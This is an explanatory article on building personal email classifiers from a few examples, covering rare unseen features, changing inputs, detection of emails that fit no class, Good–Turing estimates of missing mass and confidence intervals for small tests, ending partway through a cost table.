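# Personal text classifiers built from few examples: rare features, changing inputs, and detecting texts that fit no class

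## How a personal classifier is built from a few examples, and three ways it can fail

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. The most familiar example is a spam filter, which a mail company builds once and applies to everybody. A personal classifier instead follows one person's criteria. For example, Ines wants a program to sort her email into "important" and "unimportant". She considers appointments and anything from a colleague or relative important, and shop promotions unimportant. Her neighbour, who uses discount codes often, would label the promotions important.

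Part of what makes an email important is not in its text. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) quantified this for one real inbox in Italian and English. Two people labelled 60 of the emails without seeing the owner's labels. They largely agreed with the owner on what kind of message each email was (a request, an update, a newsletter), but their agreement on whether it needed a reply was little better than chance. The owner said 18 of the 60 needed a reply, while the other two said 5 each.

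Researchers have studied email sorting for three decades, and for much of that time, building a classifier for one person took a few hundred labelled messages. With large language models, it takes only a handful, or none if the person can describe what belongs in each class. A classifier built from between one and a few dozen labelled examples is called a few-shot classifier.

### Three ways to build one

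The oldest way to build a personal classifier is to train a small model on labeled examples. A program turns each email into numbers, for instance by counting its words and giving more weight to words that few emails contain. A statistical model such as logistic regression then learns how strongly each word indicates each class, and classifies a new email by adding up the scores of its words. Lucca trained such a model on about two hundred labels, an afternoon's work for the owner. It sorted emails into six types with 77% accuracy, against 74% for the best language model (a difference that could be due to chance), and took less than a millisecond per email. It never predicted the two rarest types, which had only five and three examples in the inbox.

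Alternatively, the person can skip training and show the examples to a language model. The prompt contains the classifier's purpose, the class names and a few labelled emails, followed by the new email, and the model writes the name of a class. But the model has to process all the examples again with every new email, and long emails soon reach the prompt's length limit. The examples also don't always help. When Lucca added three per class to the prompt of Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, accuracy went from 74% to 73% and the cost per email rose at least sixfold.

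The remaining option is a class description, a short text that states what belongs in a class. Ines might write that "important" covers colleagues, family, friends and appointments, and that "unimportant" covers promotions, newsletters and automatic notices. Such descriptions can make a classifier much more accurate. Lucca had several models assign 352 emails to the owner's projects. The best model, Nimble v4-max, was right 28% of the time when it had only the projects' names, and 68% of the time when it also had a one-line description of each project.

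Since September 2026 there has also been a product made for this kind of task, called a typed decision model. Tang and Zheng (2026) define it in *Typed Decision Models* as a model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. Almeida (2026) announced the first such model, from the company TypeSafe, in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. A month later, Smith (2026) reported a rival from Microsoft in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*.

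*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for people with no programming experience to build a filter for YouTube comments under political videos: labelling examples, writing keyword rules, and instructing a language model, with examples in the prompt if they liked. Each of the 37 participants first labelled 100 comments as a private test set, then spent 15 minutes on each method. The instructed model had the highest recall (the share of unwanted comments it caught), 20 to 23 percentage points above the other two methods, but overall accuracy did not differ. On average, the instructed model came within 5% of its best score in the first five minutes and improved little after that. Participants found labelling easiest when they could recognise what they disliked on sight but could not define it. Their rankings of the three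 methods showed no clear favourite.

Later tools therefore combine several kinds of input. In *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), a filter consists of a description, criteria for what counts and what does not, and four labelled examples. The person revises the filter as mistakes turn up.

### Build Your Own Classifier

*BYOC* (Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023), short for Build Your Own Classifier, is the most direct test of class descriptions on people's own email. It dates from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so its accuracies are out of date, but the method and its weaknesses are still instructive. When people describe their classes unaided, they forget relevant situations, so BYOC has a language model interview them.

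Ines would start by stating her purpose and naming her two classes, with a first description of each if she has one. The program then fetches one of her emails. Suppose it is from a doctor who recommends a purchase and also invites her to book an appointment. GPT-3.5 generates a question that only she can answer, such as whether emails about health count as important, along with a reason for the question. After she answers, it generates a follow-up, perhaps about whether other kinds of appointments matter too. After three questions, the model predicts the class and explains its prediction. Ines enters the correct class and, if necessary, corrects the explanation. The model then rewrites the class descriptions, adding the new information and keeping what was there before. After a wrong prediction, it can revise the descriptions of both the correct class and the one it predicted. The program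 then fetches the next email.

When she stops, she can edit the result by hand. GPT-4 then classifies each new email from the purpose, the class names and the finished descriptions, without using the examples.

Thirty people tried this on their own mail. Each supplied 30 of their latest 100 emails: ten to build the classifier, ten for validation and ten for the final test. Of the 900 emails, 36% were important to their owners. Bohra and colleagues compared the finished descriptions with prompts that they extended one ingredient at a time:

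| What the classifier had to go on | Accuracy on the test emails |
|---|---|
| The person's own first descriptions (zero-shot) | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised instead of cut off | 71.0% |
| The same, plus the ten labelled examples | 74.7% |
| The same, plus the person's explanations | 74.7% |
| The same, plus all questions and answers | 76.7% |
| BYOC: the rewritten descriptions, without the examples | 90.0% |
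| One small model trained on all 30 people's examples together | 78.3% |

The zero-shot figure is poorer than it looks, since a program that called every email unimportant would have been right about 64% of the time. The jump from 76.7% to 90.0% is surprising because both prompts drew on the same ten emails and answers, and the only change was replacing the raw record with a digest. The bottom row supports the case for personal classifiers, since a model with thirty times as many examples did worse than one built from each person's own.

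The 90% may be a little too high. The participants labelled their test emails after building the classifier, so the interview may have nudged their labels towards the descriptions it had produced, which would favour BYOC over the other rows. The 300 pooled test emails are enough to establish a gap of 15 points, but each person's share is too small to estimate their classifier's accuracy precisely. A classifier that got nine of ten emails right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

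A second experiment used abstracts of academic papers in eleven subject classes, with three labelled abstracts per class. BYOC reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for putting examples in the prompt and 94.5% for the best model trained on the full set of 4,588. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions instead of GPT-3.5, BYOC's accuracy fell to 63.2%. GPT-4's descriptions were longer and stayed close to the details of the few labelled abstracts, which can make a description accurate for every example but poor for the class as a whole.

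Bohra and colleagues point out a similar weakness. Because people label very few texts, it is likely that "rare features of the text would not be accounted for". These features did not come up during the interview, and the person did not think of them. A feature found in one email in fifty will usually be absent from a sample of ten. Bohra and colleagues discuss two safeguards but tested neither. They suggest that future work might detect when a text "does not seem to conform to any of the classes" as described, and they expect real deployments to include a way for the classifier to decline to assign a class.

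The classifier they did test had no "none" answer. Its last step compared GPT-4's output with the class names and returned an error if nothing matched, which rarely happened. This checked only the form of the output, not whether the email fitted a class. The prompts for the building stage even include an instruction to make a "best guess" where the person's criteria do not cover a case. Adding a "none" option is easy, but most of the typed decision models in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) chose it for only 6% to 27% of the requests that called for it.

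### A recall notice, a school bulletin and a stranger's operation

The proposed detector would have only partly solved the problem of rare features, because an email can fit the wrong description well. Suppose Ines has finished her interview and her descriptions read roughly as above. Three emails arrive over the following months, and the classifier fails on each for a different reason.

A shop emails Ines that the child seat she bought last year has a faulty buckle and that she must stop using it. The message comes from the shop's marketing address and has the layout of its promotions. Ines would call it important, but none of her ten examples was a product recall and no question covered one. The description of "unimportant" therefore fits the email fairly well, and the classifier archives it. This failure comes from a rare feature, which is a property that affects a text's right class but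 occurs in only a small share of texts. The right class was available, and one more example or line of description would have been enough for the classifier to choose it. A detector that looks for emails matching no description would not have flagged this one, because it matches the description of the wrong class.

A classifier can also fail because of distribution shift, which is any difference between the texts or labels used to build it and those that occur in use. In spring, Ines labelled the local primary school's weekly bulletin unimportant. In September her son starts at the school, and a bulletin with the same wording is now important, but the classifier still applies her spring criteria. More care in spring could not have prevented this error, because the label was correct then. Here the labels changed, but the texts can change too, as when a new job brings senders and subjects she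 never had before. The BYOC study could hardly have detected such failures, because each person's building and test emails came from the same latest hundred.

Then a hospital emails Ines to confirm an operation on Thursday at eight. The email is meant for a Mr Haugen, whose address differs from hers by one letter. She does not want it among her important emails, but she does not want it archived unread either, since somebody should tell the hospital. The email is a no-class input, a text that belongs to none of the classes the classifier was given. (Researchers also speak of out-of-scope or open-set inputs.) A text whose right class is among those offered is a covered input. The classifier needs a way to decline to assign a class, and an extra example of an important or unimportant email does not give it one.

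If Ines uses "unimportant" to mean "everything else", every email has a class by definition, and she doesn't need to worry about emails that fit no class. Whether such emails exist depends on what the person means by the classes, which can be easy to overlook when the labels are two opposites. It is much harder to overlook when each class is defined by its own content. The owner of Lucca's inbox sorted mail by project, and 26 of 231 emails fit none of the projects.

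Changes in the inputs can also produce texts that fit no class. In a later, larger round of labelling on that inbox, 13 of 352 emails belonged to projects that began after the owner wrote the descriptions.

A text's being unusual may be a useful hint that it fits no class, but the two properties are separate, and a classifier that is good at detecting one can be bad at detecting the other. Many methods, known as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, flag inputs unlike those a model was built on. Suppose Ines's sister sends a wedding invitation in rhyme, in Portuguese, from an address she has never used before. It resembles none of the ten examples, yet it is from a close relative and plainly important. The hospital's message about the operation reads almost word for word like the dentist's reminder that Ines labelled as important during her interview. A method that relies on resemblance would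 flag the invitation and miss the hospital's message, even though the hospital's message is the one that fits no class.

### Scoring a detector on ten emails

Most detectors give each email a rejection score, which is higher the less the email seems to fit any class, and reject everything above a chosen threshold. Suppose that one of them has scored ten of Ines's emails (the scores are invented):

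| Email | Right class | Rejection score |
|---|---|---|
| A page of garbled characters | none | 0.90 |
| Her sister's rhymed invitation | important | 0.80 |
| Minutes meant for another Ines | none | 0.70 |
| A debt notice to the previous tenant | none | 0.55 |
| The recall of the child seat | important | 0.40 |
| A newsletter in a new layout | unimportant | 0.30 |
| Mr Haugen's operation | none | 0.20 |
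| A colleague's question | important | 0.15 |
| The dentist's reminder | important | 0.10 |
| A shoe sale | unimportant | 0.05 |

Four of these emails are no-class inputs and six are covered. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector rejects the top four emails, which are three no-class inputs and one covered input, the invitation. The detection rate is the share of no-class inputs that it rejects, which is three out of four, or 75%. The false-rejection rate is the share of covered inputs that it wrongly rejects, which is one out of six, or 17%.

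The detection rate and the false-rejection rate rise together. To detect the text about Mr Haugen's operation as well, Ines would have to lower the threshold below 0.20. At 0.18 the detection rate is 100%, but the detector also rejects the invitation, the recall and the newsletter, which raises the false-rejection rate to 50%. A detection rate therefore means little on its own, since a classifier that rejects every text would also score 100%.

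AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up the ranking without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random no-class input gets a higher rejection score than a random covered one. Four no-class and six covered emails make 24 pairs. The garbled page scores above all six covered emails. The minutes and the debt notice each score above five, all but the invitation, and the operation above three. That is 19 pairs out of 24, an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is what random scores would give on average and 1 means that every no-class input ranks above every covered one. (A tied pair would count as half.)

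The false-rejection rate counts every rejected covered email as an error, even if the classifier would have sorted it wrongly. The recall notice is a covered email, so rejecting it would count against the detector. But the classifier was about to archive it, and Ines would have been far better off if the detector had set it aside for her to review.

The share of inputs that fit no class doesn't affect either rate or AUROC, but it does affect the pile of rejected emails that Ines has to look through. If 4 emails in 200 fit no class, instead of 4 in 10, a detector with the same 75% and 17% rates would find three of them and wrongly reject about 33 others.

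## How much a handful of examples leaves unseen

None of Ines's ten examples was a product recall, which was the most likely outcome with so few examples. If recalls make up a share p of her mail, an email picked at random has a 1 − p chance of being something else, and the chance that n randomly picked emails are all something else is (1 − p)^n. For a feature present in 5% of emails, the chance that ten examples all lack it is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

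| Share of emails with the feature | Missing from 10 examples | From 30 | From 100 | From 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

A feature found in about 7% of emails is as likely to be missing from a set of ten examples as present. Rarer features need far more labels than anyone would want to provide. Ines would have to label 299 emails to have a 95% chance of seeing a feature found in 1% of emails even once. Seeing it once may not be enough, since Lucca's small model never predicted the two rarest types of email.

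The formula assumes that the examples are a random sample of the mail the classifier will sort. In practice, people use whatever mail is at hand. The participants in the study by Bohra and colleagues used only recent mail. An email that only comes in tax season can't turn up in a hundred emails from October, so for seasonal features the chance of a miss is higher than the one in the table.

### What ten examples can rule out

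The same formula gives an upper limit on how common a feature could be if it never appeared in ten random emails. Setting (1 − p)^10 equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A feature in more than 26% of emails would be missing from ten random examples less than one time in twenty. If Ines never saw a feature, she can therefore rule out with 95% confidence that it is in more than 26% of her mail, but she can't rule out from the examples alone that it is in a fifth of it.

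For larger samples, the upper bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Painsky (2022) derives it in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the equation becomes np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of some side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. The rule gives 10% for 30 examples (the exact figure is 9.5%) and 1.5% for 200. For ten examples it gives 30%, which is somewhat too high.

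Both versions apply only if Ines names the feature before she looks at the examples. If she looks first and then asks about the kinds of email that are missing, the bound has to be wider, because each missing kind is another chance that a common one was left out by bad luck. Painsky derived a bound that covers all the missing kinds at once, however many there are, provided that each email belongs to exactly one kind. For ten examples, it is about 34%.

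### Why rare features are common

Ines could tolerate missing one feature that appears in one email in fifty, but her mail has many such features. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 of them, each present in 2% of emails and independent of the others. Each has an 82% chance of being absent from her ten examples, so about 41 of the 50 go unseen. The probability that a new email contains none of those 41 is 0.98^41, or 44%, so 56% of new emails contain at least one feature missing from her examples. With 30 examples the figure is still 42%, and with 200 it is about 2%.

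Real features are not independent, and this greatly affects how many new emails contain an unseen feature. An email with a recall notice, for example, usually also has a product number and a safety warning. If all 50 features always occurred together, in the same 2% of emails, ten examples would usually miss all of them, but only 2% of new emails would be affected. If no two features ever occurred in the same email, every email would have exactly one (50 times 2% is 100%), and 82% of new emails would have an unseen feature. In all of these cases, a new email has 0.82 unseen features on average. Correlation only changes whether those features are spread over many emails or concentrated in a few.

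Real language has a much longer tail than 50 equally rare features. Shakespeare's writings contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 occur exactly once. From these counts, Efron and Thisted (1976) estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more words that do not appear in his writings. Ten emails are a far smaller sample and will leave out nearly all rare features.

### Estimating the unseen from what appeared once

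Ines doesn't know how many rare features her mail has, so she can't repeat the calculation above for her own inbox. But she can estimate the missing mass, the total probability of the kinds that have not yet appeared, without that number. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, asked how likely the next animal in a random sample is to belong to a new species. He estimated this probability as the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals in the sample. Good credited the formula to Alan Turing, and it is now called the Good–Turing estimator.

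The estimate works because comparing each of the ten emails with the other nine shows about how often an email is of a new kind. If there are three newsletters, two promotions and five emails that are each the only one of their kind, those five have no match among the other nine. That is half of the emails, and an eleventh should be of a kind not found in the first ten about equally often. The estimate is therefore 5/10, or 50%.

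The estimate is slightly too high on average, because its expected value for ten emails is the expected missing mass after nine, which is a little more than after ten. The expected estimate is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1) over all kinds, while the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^n. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a short proof that the difference is never more than 1/n, which is ten percentage points for ten emails. The proof also holds if one counts only the kinds of interest, so Ines can count only the features she cares about, which are those that bear on whether an email is important.

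An email usually has several features, so sorting emails into kinds is a simplification. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, showed that nearly the same calculation works for features that occur together. Ines counts the features that appeared in exactly one email and divides by the number of emails. If there are 14 such features among ten emails, the next email should contain about 1.4 new features. This is an average count, so it can be greater than 1. About three in four emails would contain at least one new feature if the new features occurred independently, and fewer would if they occurred in bunches.

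The estimate assumes that the ten emails and the next one are drawn at random from the same mail. Correlation between features doesn't bias the estimate on average, but it makes any single estimate less reliable, since one strange email with ten features found in no other email raises the estimate by one feature. Ines also has to decide what counts as a feature, because if she lists every turn of phrase, nearly all of them will have appeared only once.

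### How far off the estimate can be

Good warned that his results apply better when more species have appeared exactly once, and ten emails can't supply many such features. In the invented inbox with 50 features, the true average is 0.82 new features per email, and the estimate would typically be off by about 0.3, which is accurate enough to tell Ines that a lot is missing. But she can't know whether her own inbox is like the invented one. Ayed and colleagues give a 95% interval that holds for any set of feature frequencies, as long as the features are independent. If her ten emails contained 30 different features, 14 of them appearing only once, the interval would run from 0 to about 7 new features per email. The interval narrows quickly with more data. In one of their simulations with 50 samples, it ran from 4.9 to 9.9 around a true value of 7.0.

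When each email has a single kind, the worst case is just as discouraging. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the Good–Turing estimator's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For ten emails, this means a typical error of about 25 percentage points, so the 50% in the example above could easily be 25% or 75%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes an estimator with far less bias than Good–Turing, but this doesn't help much with ten emails because most of the error comes from chance. Bias caused barely 1% of the squared error at ten samples in the simulation by Ayed and colleagues where the most common feature is in every sample, the next in half of them, the next in a third and so on.

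According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator of the missing mass has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every possible distribution, even as the amount of data grows. Guaranteeing that the error shrinks therefore requires some assumption about how common the rare kinds are. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by pursuing a more limited goal. It adds one to both numbers in the fraction and uses the result to test whether the next text is of a new kind, with an error guarantee at any sample size.

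Counting kinds of email is also difficult in practice because hardly any two emails are the same. Ines really wants to know how often a new email will resemble none of her examples. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* that putting each example aside in turn works for estimating this too. Ines would fix a rule for when two emails are similar, then count how many of her ten have no similar email among the other nine. For any rule chosen beforehand, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studied how often a new text resembles one that appeared exactly k times, and found that overlaps between the groups of similar texts don't make the error grow any faster. But these guarantees are about large samples. For texts that appeared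 once, Yi's bound allows a typical error of 15 percentage points with a thousand examples, and with ten it doesn't rule out an error of any size.

### What to make of a feature that appears once

If one of Ines's ten examples had been a recall notice, she couldn't have known from those ten emails whether to keep it or discard it as a fluke. A feature seen once in ten emails could plausibly appear in as little as 2% of her mail or as much as 40%.

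This uncertainty is central to the long-tail theory, which Feldman (2019) proposed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* to explain why the best models memorise even odd and seemingly useless training examples. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them rare. Some will have exactly one example in the training data. Memorising that example gains almost nothing if the subpopulation is extremely rare. But if the subpopulation makes up around 1/n of the data, where n is the number of training examples, it will come up again, and memorising the example improves accuracy on all of it. A single example doesn't show which case applies, so an algorithm has to memorise all the lone examples to avoid losing the useful ones.

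Feldman also calculated how much the error rate rises when an algorithm fails to fit rare examples. The calculation assumes 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the examples will be the only ones of their subpopulation, and an algorithm that fails to fit them will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. With ten balanced classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, so this is an increase of almost half.

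The theory applies only partly to a personal classifier. Feldman's calculation covers cases where the algorithm can't work out a subpopulation's label from the other examples, but a language model that has read about product recalls may well guess correctly that they matter. The argument for keeping lone examples doesn't depend on sample size, though, so a detail from a single email may deserve its own line in a class description. A follow-up, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), suggests that memorised rare examples can also help with new cases that combine their features.

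### A small test set misses the same things

Ines might hope that a test will reveal what her examples missed. She labels ten more emails, and the classifier gets nine right. To work out what this says about its true accuracy, statisticians recommend the Wilson interval. With n test emails, a share a of them correct, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(na + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z √(na(1 − a) + z²/4) / (n + z²).

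The midpoint is roughly the accuracy you would get after adding two right and two wrong answers to the real ones, which pulls the estimate away from extremes that a small sample can't support. For nine out of ten, the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The slightly wider range given earlier comes from the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method. Even ten out of ten only shows that the accuracy is probably above 72%.

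The textbook formula, a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n), is unreliable for tests this small. For nine correct answers out of ten it gives 71% to 109%, and for ten out of ten it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such formulas on simulated tests with a known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The Wilson interval stayed close to its target rate throughout. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that for accurate classifiers tested on fewer than 50 texts, the textbook interval sometimes contained the true value only 60% of the time or less.

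Anglin also calculated how many labels a useful test needs. If the true accuracy is 90%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 40 test emails, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 145. If Ines wants to know what share of her important emails the classifier finds, only the important ones count towards those totals. Bohra and colleagues found that 36% of their participants' mail was important, and at that rate she would need to label about 110 emails to get 40 important ones.

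Even a test of that size is a poor check on any particular rare feature. Suppose the classifier gets every recall notice wrong, and recalls are 2% of Ines's mail. Her ten test emails have an 82% chance of containing no recall, just as her ten examples did. Across all her mail, this failure lowers accuracy by only two points, a drop too small to see in a test of ten emails and very hard to see in a test of 145.

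Testing on the original ten examples does not reliably show how well the classifier will handle new mail, particularly if Ines has been correcting mistakes by adding them to the prompt. Feldman and colleagues analysed classifiers of this type, which combine a general rule with a list of memorised exceptions. Such a classifier gets all its examples right because it has memorised the ones its rule gets wrong. It errs only when a text is not among the examples and the rule misjudges it, so its error rate is the part of the missing mass where the rule fails. They propose estimating this error rate as the share of examples that occur only once and that the rule misjudged. If Ines's descriptions alone misjudged two of her ten emails and she added both as exceptions, the classifier would score ten out of ten, but its estimated error on new mail would still be 20%. Feldman and colleagues prove that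 the estimate becomes accurate with enough data when the general rule comes from a sufficiently simple family or depends little on the particular sample.

### Ten emails from the same few people

All these calculations treat ten emails as ten independent draws. Emails from the same thread share a subject and most of their features, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated emails. In the extreme case, two threads of five emails each count as only two draws. If 5% of threads have a certain feature, the chance of missing it is then 0.95², or 90%, compared with 60% for ten unrelated emails.

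Anglin adjusts test results using the design effect, a correction from survey research. It equals 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of texts per person and ρ measures how alike the classifier's results are on texts by the same person, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose Ines's ten test emails come from five senders, two from each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1.5, so the ten emails count as about 6.7 independent ones. Anglin recommends a further correction when there are few people, because a small group doesn't show how much people differ. With five senders, this correction lowers the effective sample size to about 3.3. If the classifier gets nine of the ten emails right, the interval for its accuracy then runs from 38% to 99%.

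How much this matters depends on who will write to Ines. If the same five people send nearly all her mail, a classifier that has learned their habits will keep doing well, and testing it on their emails is fair. The correction applies when the classifier must also sort mail from strangers.

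## What a classifier does with a feature it was never shown

An unseen feature does harm only if it causes the classifier to mislabel an email. Suppose the online shop where Ines buys her contact lenses emails her a coupon for 20% off her next order, valid until Sunday. She needs new lenses every three months and wants the discount, so the email is important to her. Bohra and colleagues use coupons as an extreme example of personal criteria, because most people treat them as junk mail while a few look for them. None of Ines's ten labelled emails had a coupon, but one was a shoe sale, which she labelled unimportant. A trained model, a language model given her examples and a language model given her class descriptions would probably all archive the coupon, each for a different reason.

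### A trained model skips the words it has no weight for

A logistic regression that sorts emails into two classes adds up a score,

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where each x measures how much of a word the email contains, each w is the weight the model learned for that word, and b is a constant. The probability of "important" is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The list of words comes from the training emails. A word that occurred in none of them isn't on the list, so it adds nothing to the score.

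For the coupon, the sum might look like this (the weights are invented, and each x is simply 1 if the word occurs):

| Part of the email | Contribution to z |
|---|---|
| "unsubscribe", which occurred in the shoe sale and a newsletter | −0.9 |
| "order", which occurred in the shoe sale | −0.4 |
| "Sunday", which occurred in a message from a cousin | +0.3 |
| "coupon", "contact" and "lenses", which occurred in no example | 0 |
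| The constant b | −0.2 |

The total is −1.2, which makes the probability of "important" 23%. The word "coupon" does not affect the score, and replacing it with "recall" would not change the result. The score depends on the remaining words, and the most influential one here is in the footer.

If an email contains no familiar words, like the invitation in Portuguese, only b determines the prediction. After ordinary training, b favors the class with more examples, so the model usually predicts that class. Training the model to count errors on rare classes more heavily removes much of this effect. Lucca did this, but the model still never predicted the two rarest types of email.

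Two refinements let a trained model use unfamiliar words. The first is to count fragments of three to five characters as well as whole words, so that "coupons" shares most of its fragments with "coupon". On Lucca's inbox, this raised accuracy on message type from 77.1% to 78.5%. The second is to replace word counts with a sentence embedding, a list of numbers from a pretrained network that gives texts of similar meaning similar numbers. This was less accurate than word counts, scoring 69% with a multilingual embedding and 55% with an English one. The 55% is slightly below what the program would have scored by always answering "update". An embedding wouldn't have helped with Ines's coupon either, since it would have placed the email close to the shoe sale.

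If Ines adds the coupon email as an eleventh example, "coupon" gets a positive weight, but so do "contact" and "lenses", and the weight of "unsubscribe" becomes less negative. One example isn't enough to determine which of the words made the email important.

### A language model falls back on what most people want

A language model can recognise a coupon in any common language, even if the email never uses the word "coupon", but it doesn't have Ines's opinion of this one.

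Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences from examples in the prompt. At each example's label, the model stores what kind of sentence came before it. When the model reaches the new sentence, it compares that sentence's kind with the stored kinds and copies the label of the matching examples. Gao used arbitrary labels, so the models could not have guessed the answers from the label names. If a larger model does something similar with Ines's prompt, it will classify the coupon as a shop promotion, match it with the shoe sale and answer "unimportant". Her examples attach labels to kinds of email that the model can already distinguish, and it probably doesn't distinguish coupons for things Ines was going to buy anyway from other promotions.

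Earlier experiments also suggest that examples mostly help a model find a task it can already do. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that replacing the labels in prompts with random ones only marginally reduced the performance of 12 models, including GPT-3. When researchers flipped the labels in other experiments, small models often ignored the flipped labels, while larger ones could follow them. A capable model can therefore learn an unusual preference from examples, but only if the examples contain it.

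When the examples don't settle a question, the classifier relies on general knowledge. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) demonstrates this for predicting numbers. In 25 tasks, the examples fitted two different relations equally well, and only the variable names hinted at which was right. The typical prediction followed the names in all 25 tasks. Swapping the names switched it to the other relation in all 25, and with anonymous names it favoured neither. Similarly, Ines's ten emails fit equally well with her wanting the coupon and with her not wanting it.

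This fallback helps whenever she agrees with most people. Most parents would want to know that their child's car seat has a faulty buckle, so a language model has a good chance of classifying the recall notice correctly without an example, as long as nothing in the prompt suggests otherwise.

### Class descriptions leave cases out or cover too much

Ines's description of "unimportant", however, covers "promotions, newsletters and automatic notices". A coupon is a promotion, so a model that follows her description will archive it. If she had written "advertisements for clothes and shoes" instead, her description wouldn't cover the coupon, and the model would rely on general knowledge and probably archive it anyway.

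The interview that Bohra and colleagues designed can catch an overly broad phrase. Their fictional user describes unimportant emails as "promotions, other". Only the program's question about her doctor's email reveals that health emails don't belong under "other". Without that question, "other" could have included every kind of email she had forgotten to mention.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had language models label comments for toxicity using definitions from other datasets. With broad definitions, such as one that counted any disruptive behaviour in a game, the models labelled 9 to 13 percentage points too many comments as toxic. With narrow ones, which required an attack on someone's race, religion or similar trait, they labelled 7 to 12 points too few. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%. A description that wrongly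 covers the coupon is therefore unlikely to lower the model's stated confidence. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may give different figures.

More detailed descriptions do help with borderline cases. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models sort news reports into 15 kinds of political event. With label names alone, the average score (macro-F1, explained below) was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. One of these rules was that peacekeepers sent to help count as aid, although most troop movements count as military mobilisation. But reversing the order of the entries in the longest version changed 21% of the predictions, while overall accuracy hardly moved, so on many texts the answer depended on something other than the content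 of the rules.

### Eleven systems on one inbox

Lucca's study from October 2026 shows the effects of these mechanisms on real mail. It compared eleven systems, including a logistic regression, several typed decision models, and language models that write out their answers, on 231 emails: 132 updates, 53 newsletters, 20 requests, 5 offers, 3 spam emails and 18 others. The logistic regression, trained on about two hundred labels at a time, was the most accurate on every question about the emails. But on each question, at least one model running on a company's servers was close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

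The logistic regression never predicted offers or spam, but this barely lowered its accuracy because those eight emails are only 3.5% of the total. Macro-F1 reflects the failure better because it is the plain average of each class's F1 score, so the three spam emails count as much as the 132 updates. A class's F1 score combines the share of its emails that the classifier finds with the share of the predictions for that class that are right. The logistic regression had a macro-F1 of 0.47 and Gemma 4 26B had 0.54, even though Gemma was less accurate overall.

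The language models did predict the rare types, but far too often. Lucca later went through 1,322 unlabelled emails and checked all 118 that either Gemma or the typed decision model Nimble had classified as an offer or spam. Only three were offers and seven were spam. Gmail had already removed most of the real spam, and the models' general concept of commercial mail was too broad for the remaining emails.

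Putting examples in the prompt did not reliably fix this. With three examples per class, Gemma did no better. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B gained one point of accuracy and nine points of macro-F1, but both gains could be due to chance.

### The emails that needed action

The owner's program used the email type chosen by the classifier to decide whether to draft a reply, create a task or ignore the email as noise. Of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task, the logistic regression ignored 12, one of the worst results, although it was the most accurate system at sorting emails by type. Gemma 4 26B, the best of the language models that write out their answers, ignored 3.

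Gemma missed less because it ignored less, which left more noise in the inbox and created more pointless tasks. To compare the two kinds of mistake, Lucca gave each a price:

cost = c·m + t + 0.5·d + n.

Here m is the number of emails that needed action but were ignored, t the number of useless tasks, d the number of useless draft replies and n the number of noise emails left in the inbox. The owner chooses c, which is how many times worse a missed email is than a useless task. With c = 10, the results were:

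| System | Missed (of 68) | Useless tasks | Useless drafts | Noise left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 129.5 |
| The same, with a threshold chosen by cost | 7 | 3 | 7 | 33 | 109.5 |
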